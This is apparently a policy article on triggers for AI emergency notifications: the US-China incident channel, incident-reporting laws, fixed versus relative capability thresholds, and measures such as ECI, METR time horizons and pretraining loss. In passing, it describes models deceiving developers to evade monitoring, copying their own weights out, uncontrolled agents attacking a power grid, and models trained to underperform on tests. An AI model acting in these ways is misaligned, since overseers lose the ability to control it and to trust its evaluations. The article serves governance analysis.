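# Absolute Capability Thresholds and Relative-Jump Triggers for AI Emergency Notification

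## AI emergency notification and the two kinds of trigger

In AI governance, emergency notification is a prompt warning from one party to another that an AI system has become dangerous or is about to. A company that develops AI models may have to warn its government, or one government may have to warn another. The first purpose of the warning is to give the recipient time to act. Suppose a new model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. With early warning, a government can press hospitals and power companies to patch their systems and ask the developer to hold back the release, instead of only repairing the damage after an attack.

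Rival states can also use a warning to explain an incident. For example, an AI agent (a model that takes actions on computers by itself) might escape its operator's control in one country and break into another country's power grid. The country under attack would have to judge within hours whether its rival had ordered the attack. A quick message from the rival would be some evidence that it had not, but not proof, because a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message.

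These purposes call for messages at different times. An explanation makes sense once something has happened. A warning has to come early enough to leave time to prepare, perhaps when a model has only done well on a test, so someone must decide beforehand which test results count. A notification trigger is the condition that, once met, obliges a party to warn others within a set time.

Routine reporting follows a calendar or a product release, and most of what it contains should alarm nobody. California, for example, requires large AI developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, by default every three months. An emergency notification, by contrast, starts from an event or a measurement, is due within hours or days, and should reach someone with the authority to act on it. If a trigger produces an urgent message every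 few weeks, recipients will soon treat it as routine.

### The channel between the United States and China

The most prominent attempt to set up such warnings between states became public in New York on 20 September 2026. After talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), he said the aim was more transparency between the two leading AI powers. The talks seem to have covered more than incidents, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that the officials also discussed early warnings of potential threats.

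President Trump and President Xi then met in Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, writing on 25 September for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing a channel for AI incidents, and the Chinese State Council confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The governments promised "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" in the American text, where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and the same channel for "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. They also set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with its next round due by November in the American text and in November in the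 Chinese one, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also reports. At the same summit they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Those two sentences commit the governments to a communication channel but do not require either to use it, and they omit the early warnings that officials had discussed in New York. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported for the news site Axios that it was not clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

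A week later, Bessent gave Axios a fuller but slightly confusing account, which Brown (2026) reported on 3 October in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. Bessent still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree to it, although both governments had already announced their agreement on a channel. Most likely, they had agreed to have a channel but not on the procedure for using it. Bessent said the talks with He had covered AI agents that nobody controls and non-state groups that use AI for cyber or biological threats.

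Of the examples, an uncontrolled agent is an incident, with a date and probably a victim, while a terrorist group's ability to get biological help from a model is a capability that may exist for months before anyone uses it. Bessent's remarks about Chinese open models, which anyone can download and adapt, make the second case more pressing. Brown quotes him describing them as "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones and without guardrails. Nobody can recall such a model once copies are in circulation, so a warning issued only after the first incident comes too late to stop it spreading. Bessent also said that Beijing had become convinced of the technology's power partly because the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to the American developer Anthropic. Neither government has said whether the channel would cover a leak of that sort.

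The channel was still being set up in November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described an agreed direct line over which each government would alert the other to "serious incidents", and said that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) noted that the Treasury's text gave no start date and no details of how the two sides would handle alerts. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the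 two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not mention the alert channel. The presidents are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The only public description of the trigger is the phrase "serious incidents". It refers to something that has already gone wrong, so it suits explanation better than preparation. The governments might prefer to leave it there, because telling a rival that one of your companies has just made a large advance gives away intelligence about the race. According to The Straits Times, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) found experts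 hopeful about designated protocols for managing a crisis, with mistrust between the two governments as a main obstacle.

A government can warn other countries only about what it knows, and the developer of a dangerous model is normally the first to know about it. Bessent told Axios that the US government's reviews of new models are voluntary. International warnings therefore depend on domestic reporting requirements and on what triggers them.

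### What sets off the existing duties

Three adopted laws matter most here. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, cover the developers of the largest models. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models on the European market and adds duties for those that pose what it calls systemic risk. A 2026 draft bill from US Representative Moran would go further than any of them.

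| Duty | Status | What sets it off | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, incident reports | Law | A "serious incident", defined mainly by harm | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, notice of systemic risk | Law | A fixed amount of training computation | Two weeks |
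| Moran draft | Draft | A dangerous capability | Seven days |

Most of these duties begin with harm or an incident. California's definition of an incident has four parts, and three of them require actual injury or damage: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth part doesn't require harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But the definition excludes deception that appears in a test built to provoke it. This matters for early warning because developers would hope to find dangerous behaviour in such tests first. A test showing that a model could help make a biological weapon is also not an incident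 under any of the four parts.

New York's law sets a shorter reporting deadline, and its final version closely follows California's approach. The European duty to report serious incidents also depends on harm: death or serious damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act adds deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms. It also gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems.

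The other European duty requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks when the computation used to train a model passes 10^25 arithmetic operations. The two weeks start either when the model passes that figure or when the developer learns that it will. Since developers plan large training runs well ahead, the notice can arrive before the model exists. This trigger is already in force, is set at a fixed level, and fires before any harm. But it measures an input, and two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ a good deal in what they can do. The notice also starts a regime of supervision rather than raising an alarm.

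The AI Act comes nearest to a relative test in its definition of "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model above the computation threshold has them. The standard in this definition rises as the most advanced models improve, but it does not single out jumps, because a model that only equals the current best would qualify along with one far beyond it.

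Moran's draft would require developers to report a dangerous capability within seven days even if no one had been harmed, a case the incident laws leave out. Which capabilities they would have to report depends on how the final text defines "dangerous", though the word suggests a level of capability rather than a rate of change.

As of early December 2026, no law or international agreement known to be in force requires anyone to send a warning when an AI capability rises by a given amount or at a given speed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both used jumps in their voluntary safety policies to decide when to retest a model, a much less serious step than warning a government. A duty to notify others of a jump is so far only an idea, so the case for it has to rest on how such a trigger would work.

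### Level and change

An absolute threshold is a trigger set at a fixed level of capability, regardless of earlier levels. A relative trigger depends on the size or speed of a change from a baseline, which is an earlier level or pace. A speed limit is an example of an absolute threshold. A bank uses a relative trigger when it queries any payment far above a customer's usual spending. The bank only needs a record of what is normal for that customer, not a view on how much spending is too much. Similarly, a relative trigger can work where nobody agrees on how capable a model must be before it is dangerous.

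Judging either kind of trigger requires assuming, at least for the sake of argument, a danger level, which is the capability at which serious harm becomes possible without further safeguards. Lead time is the time between the notification and the crossing of that level. A false alarm is a notification after which no dangerous capability follows. A missed warning is a crossing with no notification, or with one that comes too late to act on.

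Three hypothetical histories show how the two triggers work. In each, a capability index starts at 150, the danger level is 180, and evaluators test the best available model every two months. The index rises by 5 points at every test in history A and by 12 points at every test in history B. In history C, it rises by 12 points once and then by 1 point at each later test.

| Month | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
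|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History A | 150 | 155 | 160 | 165 | 170 | 175 | 180 |
| History B | 150 | 162 | 174 | 186 | 198 | 210 | 222 |
| History C | 150 | 162 | 163 | 164 | 165 | 166 | 167 |

History A reaches the danger level of 180 at month 12. History B is at 174 in month 4 and 186 in month 6. If it rises evenly between those tests, it crosses 180 at month 5, when no test is run. History C ends the year 13 points below the danger level.

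Two rules now apply. The first is a relative trigger, which requires notification if the index has risen by 8 points or more since the previous test. The second is an absolute threshold set at the danger level, which requires notification if a test shows 180 or more.

| | Relative trigger (8 points per test) | Absolute threshold (180) |
|---|---|---|
| History A | No notification: missed warning | Month 12, on arrival, with no lead time |
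| History B | Month 2, with three months of lead time | Month 6, one month after the crossing |
| History C | Month 2: false alarm | No notification, and none needed |

The relative trigger does well on B, where the absolute threshold fails. It gives three months' warning, which is not long but is enough to restrict access to a model or start patching software. The absolute threshold of 180 is triggered a month late on B because the index passed 180 between tests. More frequent testing would shorten that delay, at best to zero, because a threshold set exactly at the danger level can never give any lead time.

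History A is in some ways the more worrying failure, because it is the slowest and leaves the most time to prepare, yet neither rule gives a warning during that time. The index climbs 30 points over the year, but each step is 3 points too small to set off the relative trigger, which would not fire even at 180 or 200 if the steps stayed the same size. The absolute threshold fires only on the day the danger arrives. By the definition above, that is also a missed warning for anyone who needs even a week to respond.

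The relative trigger warns correctly about history B but gives a false alarm on history C. At month 2 the two histories are identical, both having risen from 150 to 162, so any rule that uses only the index and warns about B at that date must also warn about C. By month 4 they have separated, with B at 174 and C at 163, but a rule that waited for that evidence would give only one month of lead time on B. No formula based only on the index can avoid the false alarm on C without delaying the warning about B.

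How much harm the false alarm on C does is debatable. The index rose by 12 points in two months, and an official receiving the notification might well want to know that. At 1 point per test, history C would reach 180 at month 38, three years after the notification. Calling it a false alarm therefore assumes a period within which the danger has to follow, and the parties to an agreement would have to choose that period. Such an alarm takes up some attention between friendly governments. If it passed between Washington and Beijing, it would also disclose an advance, and several in a row might persuade either side to stop sending notifications or to stop reading them.

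Some of these failures have obvious fixes. A fixed threshold somewhat below 180 would give lead time on A and B, and a rule that considers both the level and the change could treat a 12-point jump at 150 differently from the same jump at 170. But every figure in the example depends on a single index that two mistrustful parties both accept as a measure of danger, and such an index would be harder to get in practice.

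## Choosing what the trigger measures

Nobody has an index with a danger level marked on it, like the one in the three histories. A trigger could instead use tests of one dangerous capability, an index that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), the length of task a model can complete, or a model's error in predicting text. A trigger that works on one of these measures can fail on another, even with the same models on the same dates.

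### How the four candidates work

The most direct measure is a test of the dangerous act itself, or of a safe stand-in for it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes a test for biological weapons in which novices carry out a simulation of the main steps, with and without access to a model. The test measures how much access raises their success rate. If 10% of novices succeed without the model and 40% with it, the model adds 30 percentage points. Some developers' safety policies name the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk, such as helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. These developers can then compare a test result with a threshold they set in advance.

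The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives up that directness in exchange for breadth. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, computes it from models' scores on many benchmarks, using a method that educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model's expected score depends on its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. The model should score 50% when the two are equal and more when its capability is greater. Epoch estimates capability, difficulty and slope together from the scores alone, then rescales the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The approach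 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) and was meant partly to detect rapid accelerations in capability, which is close to the purpose of a relative trigger.

The formula also shows why a single benchmark is a poor guide to change. Epoch gives ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. On those figures, a model at 150 should score 72%, one at 162 should score 97%, and one at 174 should score 99.8%. History B rises through those three values in equal steps of 12 points, but the first step would raise its ARC-AGI score by 25 percentage points and the second by less than 3. As the LessWrong post *a benchmark is a sensor* explains, a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard is sensitive only to capabilities near that difficulty.

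METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses capability as a length of time. It estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, then has the model attempt them. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the 50% time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve puts the model's chance of success at one half. In March 2026 the set had about 230 tasks, the longest over 20 hours, and models typically tried each one eight times. In a note that month on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gave the curve as:

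chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For a model with a four-hour horizon and a β of 1, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour one. This is the same S-shaped curve as Epoch's, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. But Epoch infers difficulty from the models' scores, while METR bases it on how long the tasks take people, which makes METR's result easier to explain to an official.

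The fourth measure, pretraining loss, applies to a model that is only partly trained. In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. They then turn it into a usable assistant, mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers and completed tasks. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens in a test text, and lower is better. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of about 37% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.70 to about 50%.

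### Why the scale matters more for a change than for a level

A fixed threshold depends only on how the index orders the models. Rescaling the index without changing that order leaves the same models above the threshold, as long as the threshold is converted too. A relative trigger compares distances or ratios between scores, which depend on how the scale was built.

A rule that requires notification after "a 50% rise" has no meaning on the ECI, because the percentage depends on where the scale's zero is set. Epoch chose the anchors of 130 and 150 for convenience, and it could subtract 100 from every score without changing anything about the models. By month 4, history B has risen from 150 to 174, or 16%. With 100 subtracted, the same rise would run from 50 to 74, or 48%. A rule about points does have a meaning, because the rise is 24 points on either scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* likewise says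 that a single value means nothing by itself but that differences between models are meaningful.

Time horizon has a real zero, so "twice as long" makes sense, but differences can mislead. An increase from one hour to two doubles the horizon, while an increase from 20 hours to 21 is barely progress, even though both add one hour. Doublings are equal steps only on a logarithmic scale, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of METR's figures before looking for any change of pace.

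The three histories show how much the choice of measure can matter. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of time horizon. Suppose this holds exactly and an index of 150 corresponds to a horizon of one hour. The danger level of 180 is then six doublings higher, at 64 hours. History A, which climbs 5 points per test, has horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours. The next table compares the earlier trigger of 8 points per test with a trigger of 8 hours per test.

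| | Rise of 8 points since last test | Rise of 8 hours since last test | Fixed level (180 points, or 64 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History A | Never | Month 8 | Month 12 |
| History B | Month 2 | Month 4 | Month 6 |
| History C | Month 2 | Never | Never |

The fixed level gives the same dates in either unit, but the relative trigger gives a different result in every row, even though the models and their order are identical. Measured in hours, history A's steady climb has a jump at month 8, and the jump that caused the false alarm on history C shrinks to about four hours, too small to set off the trigger.

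The 8-hour rule gives a timely warning on A and no false alarm on C only because, at a steady pace of doubling, bigger steps come from higher levels. In effect it is a fixed level that nobody chose openly, so these results don't show that hours are the better unit. If history A continued, the rule would fire at every later test even though the pace of progress stayed the same. A party that wants to consider both the level and the change would do better to write both into the rule than to get one by accident from a choice of units.

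Epoch intends the ECI's scale to be linear, so that in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. This evenness comes from the formula, in which each extra point of ECI multiplies the odds of success on any one benchmark by the same factor, whatever the starting point. That is a reasonable convention, but a different S-shaped curve might fit the benchmark scores about as well and space the models differently. Two governments could still adopt the convention, as they would any unit, without being able to infer that a 12-point gain always adds the same amount of danger. Epoch itself warns that the things people care about need not be linear in its index.

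### The dispute over pretraining loss

Two leading developers argued publicly over pretraining loss in late 2026, and their exchange is the best available test of whether safety rules can rely on a single measure. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) using loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. He argued that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better text prediction, so loss should track general intelligence however much of the development work AI does. He also published the losses of OpenAI's models, and acknowledged that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

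overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, but wrote that he did not know what they would be. He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone for this was a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

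Such a limit is an absolute threshold that triggers a pause instead of a notification. Its weakness is that the number isn't clearly tied to any particular harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The window of 0.68 to 0.70 is extrapolated from one company's models. Extra caution may be sensible in that window, but a health ministry or a power company couldn't use it to decide what to prepare for.

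Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss "an excellent research tool" and published Anthropic's own curve, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists his figures, in which the index is Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

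| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The OpenAI rows are the stronger evidence. The 3-point gap between the first two Sonnets could easily be measurement error, but GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart with almost the same loss. That gap comes mainly from reinforcement learning, which taught o1 and o3 to work through a problem at length before answering. A trigger based on loss would have missed that advance, whether it used a fixed level or a change. GPT-4.5 is a problem for fixed levels in particular, because it has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points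 lower on the index. A loss threshold of 0.89 would have triggered a notification for GPT-4.5 but not for o3.

Pachocki had already conceded part of this. He noted in his post that written reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, and his limits were to rest on "other measurements" as well. So the two men disagree less about whether loss is enough by itself than about how much it should count. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much capability improves without a fall in loss. He fitted the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to their loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. Ivanov doubts that the result applies directly to the leading developers' closed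 models, especially if a limit on loss pushed those developers to improve everything else faster.

Kaplan also warns that a limit covering only pretraining gives developers a reason to move their effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. This objection is weaker against a notification trigger, because sending a warning burdens a developer much less than halting a training run. It would be somewhat stronger if the warning went to a rival government.

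Kaplan also objected that developers can change the measured loss by how they organise training or format the test text. A developer trying to avoid a limit would want its loss to look worse than it is. Ivanov gives an extreme case in which a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is otherwise. Developers can also manipulate benchmarks, and Epoch warns that optimising for them can make models look more capable than they are. Developers currently want high scores, but a duty to notify would give some of them a reason to want low ones. Epoch runs its own evaluations, which guards better against inflated results than against a model that its developer has trained to underperform.

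Even an accurately reported loss can rank two models in the wrong order. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that choosing the model with the lower perplexity does not always select the more accurate one, because perplexity depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose two models answer questions with two options each. The first gives the right answer a probability of 60% every time, so its top choice is always right, and its loss is 0.51. The second gives the right answer a probability of 90% on nine questions out of ten and 10% on the tenth. It gets one question in ten wrong, yet its loss is only 0.33.

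Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would cover more of what matters but make negotiation harder, because each added measure needs its own test and threshold.

### Comparing one developer with another

Developers cut text into tokens differently, as David Manheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Loss is an average per token, so splitting the same text into more tokens lowers it. Suppose a model's losses on a 100-token passage add up to 90, for an average of 0.90. A model that predicts the passage equally well but cuts it into 130 tokens averages 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's window.

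Dividing the total loss by the number of characters in the text, instead of the number of tokens, easily fixes the arithmetic. Ivanov made an adjustment of this kind. When Manheim objected, OpenAI staff quickly replied that adjusting was not hard and that the company had not made a specific proposal. Choosing the text is harder. OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of its own code, as Cotra and Denain (2026) describe in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, and Anthropic uses its own set. A common limit would require a shared text that every developer kept out of its training data, and nobody could easily verify that a rival had done so.

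Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two companies' curves, because each company measures loss on its own code. That would favour relative triggers, but slopes also depend on the units used. In the example above, the developer with 130 tokens would also show a slope about a quarter smaller for the same improvement. A developer's recent pace divided by its own earlier pace stays the same when the units change. Each party could report that ratio without agreeing on a common scale, provided it kept measuring the same way.

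The ECI avoids some of this because Epoch tests different developers' models on many of the same benchmarks. Private versions of the index lack this advantage. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's internal index relies on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Yet a warning may have to come before a model's release, when the developer's internal score could be the only one that exists.

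### What a level needs and what a change needs

A fixed threshold needs a known link to harm. A test of one dangerous capability comes closest to providing that link, while a general index can miss a model that is dangerous in only one field. Epoch notes that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field, so a biology model could reach a dangerous level of capability with an unremarkable score. Time horizons also depend on the field. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by sight than for software and research. A 16-hour horizon in software is therefore weak evidence of how much a model could help someone working with a pathogen.

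A trigger based on a change in score needs a scale with low noise as well as even spacing, because the difference between two scores contains the errors of both. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, or about 3 points either side. If two successive scores had independent errors of that size, the margin on the difference would be about 4.5 points. The 8-point trigger in the worked example would exceed that margin, but a 5-point trigger would only just exceed it.

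Time horizons are noisier. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a span of about three and a half doublings. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. But the estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7, and a choice like that could determine whether a trigger set at one doubling fires. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis, argues that the shape of the whole trend is uncertain too.

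The last requirement is a long, unbroken series of scores from which to take a baseline. Single benchmarks stop distinguishing between new models too quickly to provide one. On MMLU, a general knowledge test from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%, and errors in the questions put the practical ceiling near 93%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Companies have since stopped reporting it. The ECI avoids this problem by linking old benchmarks to new ones, but Epoch refits the whole index as data come in, so a past score can change after a government has used it as a baseline. METR's tasks have a similar problem to single benchmarks. In its January note, METR reported a shortage of tasks longer than two hours for evaluating future models and planned to add new ones. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and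 colleagues, 2026) described the capabilities that matter for AI research as harder to measure. If a baseline comes from an old set of tasks and the new score from a harder set, the change of tasks may account for part of any jump.

OpenAI's loss series is long for the field, covering 13 models since GPT-3.5 on one fixed text, but Mowshowitz mentions a concern that it may not correct for the company's change of tokenizer with GPT-4o. Cotra and Denain found loss falling about seven times faster since early 2026, whereas the ECI and METR's own capability index show no such acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for the discrepancy, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

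For now, it is probably better to base the fixed threshold on a test of a specific dangerous capability and the relative-jump trigger on a frozen version of a broad index such as the ECI. The parties would have to agree on two measures, but each would be used only for a purpose it suits.

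## Setting an absolute threshold with enough time to react

Someone has to decide which score on a dangerous-capability test calls for a warning, and the sensible way is to start from the harm and work backwards. The parties describe a threat scenario, identify what an AI model would need to be able to do for it to happen, choose a test that indicates this capability, and pick the danger level on that test. They then set a fixed alarm level far enough below the danger level to leave time to react.

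### From a threat scenario to a danger level

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes criteria for the early steps. Karnofsky uses "tripwire" for a capability so dangerous that developers should commit in advance to strong safeguards against it. A tripwire needs a plausible threat scenario, a real chance of damage above $100 billion (or a substantial chance of damage above $10 billion), and a description clear enough to design a test from. It should also be something that models might acquire fairly soon and that only difficult safeguards could contain. Of the six tripwires he sketches, two concern chemical and biological weapons, two cyberattacks, one mass persuasion, and one the automation of AI research.

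The requirement that a threat be difficult to guard against makes less sense for a notification. Karnofsky wanted to reserve demanding commitments for problems that need long preparation. Fraud, one of his examples, may shrink without them because banks would spend more on detection after the first incidents. But a warning takes little effort, and it could prompt the banks to act before those incidents. A list of capabilities that call for notification could therefore reasonably be longer than his list of tripwires.

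Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For biological weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Such tests are slow and expensive, so developers would mostly run cheaper ones that any model able to pass the limit eval could also pass. Failing a cheaper test is therefore good evidence that a model is not yet dangerous. Passing shows only that the model may be getting close, so these tests are better suited to an alarm level than to a danger level.

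The danger level is hard to choose because the largest increase in risk the parties would tolerate may be too small to measure. Suppose that two people a year with basic scientific training seriously try to release a known pathogen, and that the parties will tolerate one extra success in 50 years. That is one extra success in 100 attempts, so the danger level would be a rise of 1 percentage point in the success rate. If about 10% of novices succeed without a model, a study would need well over 10,000 people in each group to detect that rise reliably. In practice the parties would have to choose a larger rise that they could measure, and accept more risk than they wanted.

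Experts seem to have limited confidence in calculations of this kind. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a white paper from researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Basing capability thresholds on threat scenarios scored 1.05 on average, compared with 0.61 for studies of how much a model helps people and 0.54 for working back from a tolerable level of risk.

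### The developers' thresholds

The leading developers have written thresholds for biology and cyberattacks, mainly to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model at the High level before releasing it, and at the Critical level also requires safeguards during development. The table adds two older biological thresholds, from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as Karnofsky quoted them in 2024.

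| Developer | Field | What the model can do at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists in a well-funded team |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Known biological threats | Significantly help a non-expert to develop one, compared with other means |
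| OpenAI, 2024 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Give anyone with basic training meaningfully better help in creating one, or enable an expert to develop a novel one |
| OpenAI, 2026 (Critical) | Cyberattacks | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

The companies' biological thresholds are similar enough that two governments could probably agree on one. All three companies describe a person with little training who gets help with a known type of weapon. Their thresholds for cyberattacks have less in common, and Anthropic's table has no entry for them. That is awkward for a channel between Washington and Beijing, since Bessent named cyber threats alongside biological ones.

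None of these thresholds is a number, and Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed one. OpenAI faced this difficulty when it assessed its model Astra in August 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score shows only a model's minimum ability, and OpenAI was also concerned that the training data had contained some of the answers. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through both. Based on all this evidence, OpenAI decided that Astra met its description of a Critical capability.

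A duty to notify based on such a description would leave the developer to decide when a model fits it. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues saw this danger, giving a score of 1.54 to the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set and 1.44 to the concern that companies may play down risks to stay below them. They gave the highest score in the survey, 1.56, to the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds.

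### The case for a fixed level

With a fixed level, the recipient knows what to prepare for. If a government hears that a model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, it can tell power companies to shorten their patching schedules. A message that a score has risen by 12 points is much less useful for deciding what to do. A fixed level can also apply to a new developer's first model, which has no earlier score for comparison.

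An absolute threshold also stays fixed unless somebody amends it, and an amendment leaves a record. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its change log shows that the May version revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A company can amend its threshold alone, but anyone can compare the versions and ask whether the new one is weaker. In an agreement between two governments, both would presumably have to consent to a change.

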